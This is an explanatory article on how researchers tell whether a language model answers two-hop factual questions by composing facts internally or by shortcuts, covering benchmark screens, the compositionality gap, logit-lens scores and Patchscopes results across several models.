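# Telling Composition from Shortcuts on Single Multi-Hop Questions by Looking Inside the Model

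## What separates composing two facts from taking a shortcut?

The answer to a multi-hop question depends on linking two or more facts. For example, the answer to "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" is Yoko Ono, because John Lennon performed the song and she was his wife. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer such questions correctly and immediately, without writing anything about Lennon. Researchers collect multi-hop questions into benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions, to measure how well models combine facts they have learned. A right answer counts as a success however the model reached it. The model may recall Lennon and then his wife, or it may link "Imagine" directly to "Yoko Ono" without involving Lennon.

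In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) point out that this difference matters for model editing, in which engineers change a single fact stored in a model. For example, an engineer might change the fact about who performs "Imagine". The model's answer about the performer's spouse will also change if the model gets there by first identifying the performer, but not if it stores the link from song to spouse separately.

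### Two facts and a bridge

The usual notation writes a fact as a triple (e, r, e′), that is, a subject, a relation and an object. The example then needs two triples, (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Yang and colleagues treat each relation as a function, so that r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, and the whole question becomes

r2(r1(e1)) = e3.

The question names the head entity e1 (Imagine). The bridge entity e2 (John Lennon) links the two facts but isn't named in the question, and the answer entity e3 (Yoko Ono) is the correct answer. The first hop goes from e1 to e2, and the second hop goes from e2 to e3. Because a function needs a single value, Yang and colleagues use only relations that have one object or one object much better known than the others. The running example is of the second kind, since Lennon had an earlier wife, Cynthia Powell.

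The example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which phrases it as an unfinished sentence, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", because language models work by continuing text. The model's route to the answer is in doubt only if it learned both facts in training and answers without writing out steps. Once it writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the bridge entity is in the text and only a one-hop question remains.

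Many multi-hop benchmarks instead supply passages that contain the facts, so the model has to find and link statements in a text. This is much easier than composing facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) found that three large open models composed 100% of two-hop chains when the prompt stated the facts, but only 37% to 64% when they had to rely on memory.

### What a transformer does with the prompt

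Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller models that Biran and colleagues studied and 80 in the largest. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

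Each layer has two parts: an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes information within each token position, and attention, which moves information between positions (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). In models that generate text, attention can only move information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

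This arrangement limits where the two hops can happen. At "performer", the model has no information about which song the question concerns. The description of the bridge entity is first complete at "Imagine", and the model has to produce the answer at "is", the last token. Biran and colleagues therefore focus on these two positions. In their account, the early layers make the hidden state at "Imagine" encode John Lennon, the middle layers carry that information to "is", and the later layers retrieve Yoko Ono there.

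That is a composed route, meaning a computation that produces e3 through an internal representation of e2. It is fragile because it has to fit into a single pass through the layers. Someone who has just remembered Lennon can search their memory again from the beginning, but the model has only the remaining layers for its second hop. Biran and colleagues suggest that these layers sometimes lack the fact it needs.

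A direct route produces e3 from the question without passing through e2. The model could treat "the spouse of the performer of" as one relation and extract the answer in one step, as Biran and colleagues note, and the output would be the same two words.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Here e1 is Johansson, e2 is 1984, and e3 is the United States, because Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Games. But Johansson was born in New York, so a model that strongly associates her name with the United States can answer correctly without using the year. Macaulay Culkin was born in New York too, but in 1980. If the question were about him, the same kind of association would again give the United States, when the correct answer is the Soviet Union.

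The question is also weak because a model that ignores the name would still do best to guess the United States, which has hosted the Summer Games four times, more often than any other country.

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) describes both patterns for single facts. In subject-object co-occurrence, the model predicts the object that appears most often with the subject in its training text, regardless of the relation. In the paper's example, the model would complete "Barack Obama was born in" with Chicago, the place that appears most often with Obama, instead of Honolulu. In pattern-object co-occurrence, the model predicts the object that appears most often with the wording, regardless of the subject.

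Elazar and colleagues tested these hypotheses by drawing up a causal graph of how training text shapes predictions and using it to correct the observed statistics for confounding factors. Retraining models on altered text would have been the cleanest test, but it was far too expensive. They found that such co-occurrences influenced the predictions of the 32 models they examined. Those models fill in a blank in a sentence and are much older than today's systems, so the taxonomy probably carries over better than the effect sizes do.

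In a two-hop question, a subject-object shortcut links e1 directly to e3. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" appear together in many texts, so a model could connect them without using "spouse" or "performer". A relation-object guess instead ignores e1 and gives a name that often follows mentions of performers and their spouses.

A third kind of shortcut uses part of the head entity's name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT, an early language model, for the native language of French actors. It answered French for Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, whose surname sounds Italian, so the correct answer for Marais may also have come from his name. They then filtered a benchmark of single facts, removing questions whose answer was part of the subject's name (Apple makes the Apple Watch) and questions whose answer could be guessed from a person's name.

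BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. A variant that received a vector for the entity in place of its name lost only about one point, so the remaining questions were not simply harder. A name can also reveal the answer to a two-hop question. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tests models on a task that goes from a product to its maker to the maker's headquarters. One of the products is the Toyota Alphard, made by Toyota, which has its headquarters in the city of Toyota. A model can get the right answer by copying the first word of the question.

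### Direct routes that are not shortcuts

All these shortcuts can succeed while the model ignores part of the question, but a direct route can also use the whole question. Elazar and colleagues list a further possibility, exact match, in which the model completes a sentence memorised from its training text. A model could answer the running example this way if its training text often included the statement that Yoko Ono was the wife of the performer of "Imagine". It would be using the whole question, because the memorised sentence would no longer fit if "spouse" were replaced with "birthplace", or "Imagine" with "Thriller".

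Such a memory may not extend beyond what the model has read, and Elazar and colleagues expect a memorised wording to fail under paraphrase. A model might also learn the mapping from songs to performers' spouses in a form that survives rewording. It would then be hard to call its answers guesses, but they would still be direct, because the model would not be composing two facts to reach them.

The same model can first memorise answers to two-hop questions and later learn to compose facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on invented entities and relations, so that they controlled everything it had seen. The training data contained all the single facts and some of the two-hop questions that can be built from them. The model soon answered nearly all of those two-hop questions correctly but still failed on new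 combinations. It began to answer new combinations only after much longer training, and only when the second fact had already served as a second hop in training. Its score on the two-hop questions in the training data was near-perfect both before and after this change.

A single answer can also draw on both routes. Yang and colleagues expect a prediction to draw on several pathways, from word co-occurrence to multi-hop reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and concluded that two-step reasoning through Texas "coexists alongside" a shortcut. Anthropic's own plain-language account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), gives a simpler description, in which the model combines independent facts instead of reciting a memorised response.

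### From a score to a single question

The standard measure of failure on such questions is the compositionality gap, which Ofir Press, Muru Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023). It is the share of questions that a model gets wrong as a whole, among those for which it answers every sub-question correctly:

gap = (both hops right, two-hop answer wrong) / (both hops right).

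The gap is calculated only over questions for which the model has both facts. If a model has both facts for 60 out of 100 questions and answers 36 of those 60 correctly, its gap is 24/60, or 40%.

Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink in larger models, because they improved faster on single facts than on combining them. Results for newer models are a little better. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model they tested and 39% for the largest, though the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions. Detkov and colleagues' figures for composing from memory amount to gaps of 36% to 63%.

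Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on harder questions, such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without written steps, GPT-4 answered 9.7% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%. Padding the prompts with a count from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 60%.

The gap counts failures and doesn't measure how the model reached its correct answers. A shortcut that gives the right answer shrinks the gap just as composition would. This is true even when the count includes only questions whose single facts the model knows. A model can know that Johansson was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Games, and still answer from the association between her name and her country. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside their models on questions where the model got both hops and the combination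 right, and in many cases found no trace of the intermediate entity.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained models on invented facts to rule out memorised combinations and shortcuts, so that a right answer would itself be evidence of composition. Their models failed to compose two invented facts but could succeed when one was real. Shortcuts can't be ruled out this way for a benchmark question about John Lennon, because nobody knows everything the model's training data contained about him.

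Accuracy does not show how a model answered a particular multi-hop question, so each question needs its own label. An item label classifies one model's answer to one question, in one wording, as "composed" or "not composed". The label is specific to a model because one model can store the separate facts while another stores their finished combination.

The wording is included because rewording a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop chains in more than one phrasing. Gemma-3-1B recalled all 40 single facts and answered 11 chains correctly in each of two phrasings, but only nine chains were right in both. Two were right only in the first phrasing and two only in the second. Twenty chains is a small sample, and the counts cover answers, not the routes the model took to reach them.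 Still, a label based on one wording cannot be assumed to hold for another.

Several routes can run at once, so "composed" has to mean that the computation through the bridge entity produced the answer, whether or not other routes were also active. This definition can be awkward to apply. In the Johansson question, a model might retrieve 1984 and use it correctly, but the association with her name would have given the same answer anyway.

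## What can the answers alone reveal about a single item?

Companies rarely let outsiders see the hidden states of their strongest models, so many testers have to look for shortcuts using only the answers. They can check that the model knows each of the two facts on its own. They can also delete part of the question and see whether the answer stays the same. If they can search training text, they can drop questions whose head and answer entities appear together in that text.

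### Checking that the model knows both facts

A model can't compose facts it doesn't have, so the tester first prompts for each hop separately. For the running example, the prompts would be "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is". The two-hop question counts only if the model completes both correctly. The share of counted questions that the model answers correctly is its latent composability, where "latent" means the model writes no intermediate steps. This share equals one minus the compositionality gap.

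For a single item, the knowledge check is most useful when the model fails it. Suppose a model gives Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" but names Paul McCartney as the performer. The model probably did not reach Ono through Lennon, although the wording of the one-hop question could also explain the failure. A pass is much less informative, because it shows only that the model had the facts it needed for composition. Even the single answers may come from association, as BERT's guesses about French actors did.

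### Deleting part of the question

If a model answers from only part of a question, its answer should stay the same when the tester deletes the rest. In prompt ablation, the tester runs the question once without the head entity e1 and once without the first relation r1, then compares both answers with the original.

Removing the name from the question about Scarlett Johansson leaves roughly "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year someone was born?" A model that still answers "the United States" could have got the full question right by naming the most frequent host. Removing the first relation instead leaves her name and the Olympics but no mention of a birth year. If the model still answers "the United States", it probably has a direct link between her name and that country.

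Prompt ablation can miss a direct route that uses the whole question. A model that has memorised the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is Yoko Ono" may fail to complete it once part of it is removed. The item would then pass the test, even though the model recited the answer.

Testing a shortened prompt can also wrongly suggest a shortcut. "The spouse of Imagine is" makes little sense, but even without the word "performer", a capable model might take it to mean the performer's spouse, recall Lennon and answer Yoko Ono. And if the model really does guess on the shortened prompt, that shows only that it could guess. It may still have used the birth year to answer the full question.

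### Searching the training text

The co-occurrence filter targets subject-object shortcuts, which a model can learn from texts that mention e1 and e3 together. The tester searches the training corpus for such texts and discards every question with a match, which would include the running example.

Outsiders cannot run this search for most well-known models because the training data is undisclosed. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, point out that this also makes it impossible to diagnose why such models fail to compose. Testers search public collections of web text instead. If the pair appears there, the model has probably seen it too. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the model has not seen the pair, because the company may have used books, licensed archives or newer pages that the public collection lacks, and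 because a text can refer to a person by a nickname or in another language. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* cites the difficulty of filtering text on this scale as a reason not to draw strong conclusions about memorisation.

### What remained after screening

SOCRATES, a dataset from late 2024, combines all three screens. It contains 7,232 two-hop questions across 17 relation types and excludes questions whose head and answer entities occurred together in a proxy corpus of 4.8 billion documents. The dataset was used to test 41 models.

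They also examined an older benchmark, Compositional Celebrities, which Press and colleagues built to measure the compositionality gap. For 85.3% of its questions, e1 and e3 appear together in Dolma, a public training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. This gives a model trained on Dolma an opportunity for a shortcut, but the figure doesn't measure how often models take one.

On SOCRATES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a latent composability of 8.4% and GPT-4o 7.6%. Both were leading models in 2024 and are now several generations old, so these scores are out of date, but the differences between kinds of question are still informative. Latent composability exceeded 80% when the bridge entity was a country but was only about 6% when it was a year. Signs of the bridge entity also appeared in the hidden states more often for the kinds of question that models composed well.

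The overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. If a model gets 80% of the country questions right and 8.4% of all questions right, country questions make up at most about a tenth of the total. The same models would have looked far better at composing facts on a dataset with more country questions.

The gap between countries and years also affects how far a right answer can be trusted, even after the same screens. Suppose three in every hundred questions of each kind still yield a right answer by luck or association. Only six in a hundred year questions are answered correctly, so luck or association would account for half of those right answers. For country questions, it would account for less than 4% of right answers.

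It is not clear why countries are so much easier. Zhang and colleagues' small transformer could compose only when the second fact had already served as a second hop in training. Ordinary text often refers to a country indirectly, as the place where somebody was born or a company has its headquarters, and then mentions its capital or language. It seldom does this with years. This could explain some of the difference, but nobody can check this explanation for a model whose training text is secret.

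Scores were about three times higher on a comparison set without the screens. Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference, because the filter also changes which facts the test uses. Names that occur together tend to be famous, and models recall facts about famous people more reliably. The knowledge check doesn't correct for this, because it counts a fact the model barely recalls the same as one it would never get wrong. The model may well have composed some of the extra right answers on the unscreened set.

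### Following one model through its training

Unlike Claude and GPT-4o, OLMo 7B can be checked against its training data. The Allen Institute for AI published this small model with its training text and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The SOCRATES team could therefore search the text the model was trained on and test the model at successive stages.

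Checkpoints help distinguish the two routes because they show the order in which a model learns to answer each question. A model that composes should begin to answer the two-hop question only after it has learned both single facts, while a model with a direct link could answer it earlier. In 12 of the 13 cases examined, the order was consistent with composition.

This is the best behavioural evidence about individual real-world questions, since it doesn't depend on a proxy corpus and it tracks the answers to each question over time as well as the final answer. But there were only 13 cases, all from one fairly weak model. The order of events is also indirect evidence, since the model may learn both facts before the two-hop answer simply because single facts are easier to learn.

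### Facts invented for the test

Researchers who invent the facts know exactly what text the model was trained on, so they don't have to search it. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) uses two separate networks of invented entities, each with 5,000 single facts and 50,000 possible two-hop chains. The training text includes 10,000 two-hop sentences from one network, and no entity from the other network appears in any two-hop sentence. A model can answer new questions about the first network partly from what those sentences contained, but it has no such sentences to use for the second.

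Balesni and colleagues applied this approach to full-sized models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 693 invented chains of facts. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains, the training text included both the single facts and the two-hop questions, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 phrasings, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions.

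The models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them when allowed to write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure the probability of the correct city in two of the models, and in both it was hardly higher than that of a random answer from the test set.

The order of the facts across layers doesn't seem to explain the low accuracy. A model that stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage could fail because it has already passed the layer with the birthplace by the time it identifies Hay. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first-hop facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second-hop facts into higher ones, but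 accuracy without written steps didn't improve.

They suspect instead that the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when trained on the marriage, but to use "Hay" as an input when trained on the birthplace. Two-hop questions need one representation that works as both, and training on each fact separately doesn't require the model to form one.

Accuracy rose above zero when the two facts always appeared in the same training document. A co-occurrence filter is meant to remove such cases. Balesni and colleagues note that "Russ" becomes directly predictive of "Showing" in this setting. The model may therefore have answered correctly without using the intermediate entity, Hay.

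Their clearest success came from mixing invented and real facts. For instance, they taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The answer is Martin Odersky, and no text connects her with him. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it knew both facts in nearly all the questions it answered correctly, its latent composability was around 30%.

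A result so far above chance is strong evidence that the model composed facts on some of these questions, but it doesn't show which ones. Some questions were about a language's paradigm, which has only a few common answers, so a model could guess the right one without recalling Scala.

The success is still puzzling, because the fact about Hassan-Virtanen came from fine-tuning, just as the facts about Russ and Hay did. Perhaps the model succeeded because its earlier training data mentioned Scala in many contexts, so it already had a usable representation of the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues leave the question open.

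Karmim and colleagues found a similar dependence on earlier exposure in small models that they trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models reached 97% on single facts but close to 0% on questions such as when somebody's closest friend was born. They then added two-hop text, in nine formats, about some of the people. Accuracy on two-hop questions about those people rose to 76% in the best case. For people who never appeared in such text, it stayed at 1% to 2% in every format.

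Accuracy stayed near zero when the added text always named the bridge entity (the friend), but rose to between 54% and 71% when the text left the friend unnamed, as the test questions do. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. If so, even 76% accuracy on questions new to the fine-tuned model may involve little composition.

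### Scores on newer models

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two to four hops. They found that the training data required grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers required grew linearly.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that two-hop reasoning barely emerges in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text. His test, unlike SOCRATES, puts the facts in the prompt. Three sentences give people's birth years, three more each state that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the question asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and nearly all the models scored within five points of that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers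 reached about 50%, but this advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

An accuracy of 50% is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a model follows the link on a share p of the questions and guesses on the rest. Then

p + (1 − p)/3 = 0.5,

which gives p = 0.25. The model would be solving a quarter of the questions and guessing another quarter correctly, so only half of its right answers would involve two hops. Nothing in the answers separates the solved questions from the lucky ones.

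The large open models that Detkov and colleagues tested, by contrast, composed every chain when the prompt stated the facts. Allen-Zhu tested much smaller models straight after pretraining, before the further training that turns models into assistants. If such a model can hardly follow a link between two sentences in its prompt, a good score on a multi-hop benchmark probably comes from something other than composition.

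Greenblatt's tests give a better idea of what large models can do with facts from memory. He avoided shortcuts by joining facts that nobody has a reason to mention together. For example, Tesla died at 86 and radon is element 86, but texts about Tesla's death don't discuss radon. He also chose the question templates so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

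The count from 1 to 300 that raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score to 60% also raised its three-hop score, from 18% to 34%. No model Greenblatt tested did much better than chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but some of the others may have involved reasoning that the service didn't report.

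Scores also depended heavily on the choice of facts. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% on the standard two-hop questions and 52% on a subset with better-known facts. SOCRATES, by contrast, filters out well-known pairs. Even so, GPT-4's 9.7% on Greenblatt's questions is close to GPT-4o's 7.6% on SOCRATES, so the much higher scores of later models probably reflect real progress and not just an easier test.

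Counting to 300 adds no information about Tesla or radon, so the improvement must come from the additional computation. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports the same effect in two large open models. One of its tasks asks for the last letter of the name of an Indian state's capital. Adding meaningless tokens raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. Dots worked about as well as numbers, but tokens placed before the question didn't help. The models apparently use the extra positions to work on a question they have already read. A wrong answer on a single item may therefore show only that the model had too few token positions to compose the answer, and the item's label could change when the prompt gets longer.

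OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since gone well beyond these results. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how long a task takes humans if models can complete it without written reasoning in 50% of attempts. They found that this length had doubled roughly every year since 2019, reaching about three minutes for GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at around 15 to 40 minutes. On a lookup task with up to ten hops, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. However, most of the tasks used for the time estimates are puzzles, mathematics or code, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test only factual recall.

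One informal experiment with Astra is more relevant to single items. Belgrade's airport bears the name of an inventor, and Astra had to count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts when the question named Belgrade, and in 70% of 50 attempts when it described Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube. Accuracy fell to 62% when the question also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when it also described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

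The correct element was the same in all four versions, so a fixed guess would have scored equally well on each. The falling scores suggest that Astra's answer depended on working out the descriptions. But longer questions are also harder to read, and the difference between 70% and 62% is too small to mean much with 50 attempts each.

### An item that passes every screen

If a question passes all these tests, the model knows both facts, its answer changes when e1 or r1 is removed, and no document in the proxy corpus contains both e1 and e3. Composition is then a better explanation than it was before testing, because the most common shortcuts would have shown up in at least one of these tests. But the model may still have read e1 and e3 together in text the tester couldn't search, guessed from the head entity's name, or been lucky.

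More prompts can't remove the doubt completely. Imagine two models that give the same answers to the full question, both single-hop questions and every shortened version. One recalls Lennon on the way to Ono, while the other has a stored link from the song to the performer's spouse. No test based on those answers can distinguish them.

A question that fails a screen has an uncertain status too, so its accurate label is "unknown" rather than "not composed". When e1 and e3 appear together in training text, the model had a chance to learn a direct link between them. But it may not have learned the link from a single page among billions, and even if it did, it may also compose.

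Testers can discard the unknown items when they want to measure how well a model composes facts in general, but not when they want a label for every question in an existing benchmark. With Dolma as the corpus, the co-occurrence filter alone would leave fewer than 15% of the questions in Compositional Celebrities. Those would mostly concern people and places that rarely appear together in print, and a model's score on them could poorly predict how it handles the famous names in the rest of the benchmark.

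## How is the bridge entity read from a model's hidden states?

A model that reaches "Yoko Ono" by composition should first represent John Lennon somewhere in its hidden states. Researchers can look for this representation if the model's weights are public or if they work at the company that built it. But each hidden state is a vector of unlabeled numbers, 4,096 of them in LLaMA-2 7B, so researchers need a further method to turn it into a name.

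Bridge recall means that e2 is present in the hidden states while the model processes the two-hop question. First-hop resolution is the layer and token at which the model has turned the description "the performer of Imagine" into a representation of Lennon. Researchers mostly look at "Imagine", the last token of the description, and "is", the last token of the prompt.

### The logit lens

The simplest way to read a hidden state is to apply the model's own output layer, which is normally used only after the final layer. The logit lens applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer, giving the word the model would predict if it stopped there. This assumes that earlier layers store information in the same format as the last one, which is roughly true near the end of the model and much less so near the beginning.

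Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to define an entity recall score for the bridge entity at layer l:

EntRec(l) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) · W), read at the first token of e2.

Here x is the hidden state after layer l at the last token of the description. LayerNorm rescales x as the model would before its output layer, and multiplying the result by the matrix W gives a number for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. The score is the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name, which is "John" in the running example. It is never above zero, and a score closer to zero means stronger recall.

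Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, and the hidden state at "Imagine" gave 3 to "and", 2 to "John", 1 to "Michael" and 0 to "is". The probability of "John" would be

e² / (e³ + e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 31.19 = 0.24,

and the score would be log 0.24, or about −1.44.

That number is hard to interpret by itself because "John" is a common word and might get the same score after any song title, while an unusual name might score far lower even if the model had identified the performer. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the score with the one from an altered prompt that no longer describes the bridge entity. In entity substitution, they replace e1 so that the prompt asks about the performer of "Thriller", who is Michael Jackson. If "John" and "Michael" swap probabilities in the example, the probability of "John" falls to 0.087 and its score to −2.44. The original prompt scores higher,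 so the item counts as a rise in recall, even though "and" is the most probable token in both cases.

Entity substitution can't show whether the model used the word "performer", because a direct association between "Imagine" and Lennon would also raise the score. Relation substitution addresses this by keeping the song and replacing r1, as in "a plagiarist of Imagine". This test is demanding because a model may well recall Lennon when it reads about someone plagiarising him. Some replacements are simple negations, such as "the country which does not have Zagreb as its capital", which could easily lead the model to recall Croatia.

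Yang and colleagues made both comparisons on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, using three sizes of LLaMA-2. If the description made no difference, the original prompt would score higher in about half of the cases. The table gives the actual share, at whichever layer it was highest.

| Model | Entity substitution | Relation substitution |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
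| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The averages combine question types with very different rates. In the 70B model, the rate exceeded 0.8 for 34 of the 52 types under entity substitution and 38 under relation substitution. It reached 1.0 for questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem.

These results are good evidence that the models often recall the bridge entity, but a rise on a single item is weak evidence that the model recalled it there. If the score always rose when the model recalled the bridge and rose half the time when it didn't, a rate of 0.71 would mean that the model recalled the bridge on 42% of items and the score rose by chance on another 29%. The rates also include prompts whose facts the model didn't know, so they may increase with model size partly because larger models know more singers and presidents.

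The layer also affects how to interpret the score. The 7B model's 0.71 comes from layer 31, the last of its 32 layers (counting from 0). The model can't use that hidden state to answer the question, because no later layer can carry its contents from "Imagine" to "is". It is used only to predict the word after "Imagine", and "the performer of Imagine" could naturally continue with a comma and "John Lennon". Part of the score may therefore measure what the model might write next. The peak under relation substitution came at layer 20, early enough to help with the second hop.

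Yang and colleagues used the same grammatical pattern to check their score. They altered the hidden state slightly to increase the score, added a comma after the description, and looked at the next word. For most middle and late layers of the 7B model, the change raised the probability of the bridge entity's name more often than chance would predict. The score is thus connected to the model's ability to name the entity, but it uses only the first token of the name, so it can't distinguish John Lennon from John Legend. The problem is worse for years if the model splits numbers into digits, because every year from 1000 to 1999 then begins with the same token.

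### Patchscopes

Patchscopes uses the model to describe a hidden state in words. Researchers first run the two-hop question and save the hidden state of one token after one layer. They then run a second prompt, which lists a few well-known names (Biran and colleagues used Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung), each followed by a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x". At a chosen layer, they replace the hidden state of "x" with the saved one, and the model continues the text. If the saved state represents Lennon, the continuation should name him and describe him as an English musician.

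The output is a full name with a description, which avoids the problem of the shared first token. The hidden state also doesn't need to be in the output layer's format, because the model processes it further before producing any output. The method does assume that a vector keeps its meaning when moved to a different prompt and layer. Because the right target layer isn't known in advance, Biran and colleagues tried every target layer for each source layer and sampled three continuations each time. They counted the entity as encoded at a source layer if any of these attempts succeeded.

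They tested six models on questions that had passed the prompt-ablation screen. In the "right" group, the model answered both the two-hop question and the first hop correctly. In the "wrong" group, it knew both single facts but got the two-hop question wrong. The table shows how often Patchscopes found each entity, with the mean layer where it first succeeded in brackets.

| Model (layers) | Two-hop answer | e2 at end of description | e2 at last token | e3 at last token |
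|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | right | 56% (8.9) | 41% (15.3) | 73% (16.2) |
| | wrong | 41% (9.1) | 36% (16.4) | 47% (17.5) |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | right | 49% (7.7) | 34% (18.2) | 71% (16.9) |
| | wrong | 48% (7.4) | 37% (17.9) | 33% (16.9) |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | right | 46% (8.9) | 37% (14.3) | 74% (13.5) |
| | wrong | 46% (11.9) | 25% (15.3) | 40% (17.2) |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | right | 63% (27.1) | 46% (35.2) | 86% (30.7) |
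| | wrong | 57% (29.2) | 46% (34.5) | 50% (35.9) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | right | 75% (5.4) | 75% (11.4) | 80% (14.1) |
| | wrong | 78% (4.9) | 67% (9.2) | 65% (13.6) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | right | 73% (5.0) | 66% (12.2) | 77% (13.5) |
| | wrong | 61% (6.3) | 42% (12.9) | 52% (17.2) |

In every model, the bridge entity appears at the end of the description well before the answer appears at the last token. Composition requires this order, and Biran and colleagues read it as evidence of sequential computation. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appears somewhat later on average when the answer is wrong, which fits their suggestion that the model can resolve the first hop too late.

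The rates for the bridge entity are less encouraging for labeling single questions. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity can be read from the hidden states at the end of its description in 46% of the questions the model gets right and 46% of those it gets wrong. Averaged over the six models, the rates for right and wrong answers differ by about five percentage points, compared with 29 for the answer entity. Recalling the bridge seems to be common whether or not the model answers correctly.

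In three of the LLaMA models, when the answer is right, e3 first appears at the last token earlier on average than e2 does. That would be odd if the model had to bring Lennon to "is" before looking up his wife. The averages come from partly different questions, so they don't establish the order for any single question, but they are a reason to be careful about treating a late appearance of e2 at the last token as a step towards the answer.

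Patchscopes may miss an entity that is present in the hidden state. In the right group, the models produced e3, but Patchscopes failed to find it at the last token in 14% to 29% of cases. Biran and colleagues attribute these misses to the approximations involved in decoding a hidden state.

The search can also produce false positives. In a 32-layer model, three samples for every pair of layers make about 3,000 continuations for one token of one question, and a famous name or a large country could appear among them by chance. It would help to know how often the same search produces a comparable entity that is not the bridge, such as Paul McCartney for "Imagine".

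The second prompt may also produce a false positive because it asks for a description. If the hidden state at "Imagine" represents only the song, the model might still write that "Imagine" is a song by John Lennon. His name would then appear even though the model hadn't resolved the first hop while reading the question. Researchers could check for this by repeating the test with the hidden state from a prompt about the song's release year. If Lennon's name appears just as often, the word "performer" in the original question didn't cause it to appear.

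### When does the first hop finish?

The logit lens and Patchscopes locate the bridge entity at very different layers. In LLaMA-2 7B, the entity recall score rises most reliably at layer 31 under entity substitution, while Patchscopes first finds the bridge entity at around layer 9. A first appearance naturally comes before a peak, but Biran and colleagues found a more basic difference, which is that the two methods can give different results for the same hidden state. With hidden states from the early layers of LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes could often name the bridge entity even though it wasn't among the top tokens in the logit lens. With states from late layers, Patchscopes succeeded almost only when they inserted the state after the final layer, which is nearly the same as using the logit lens.

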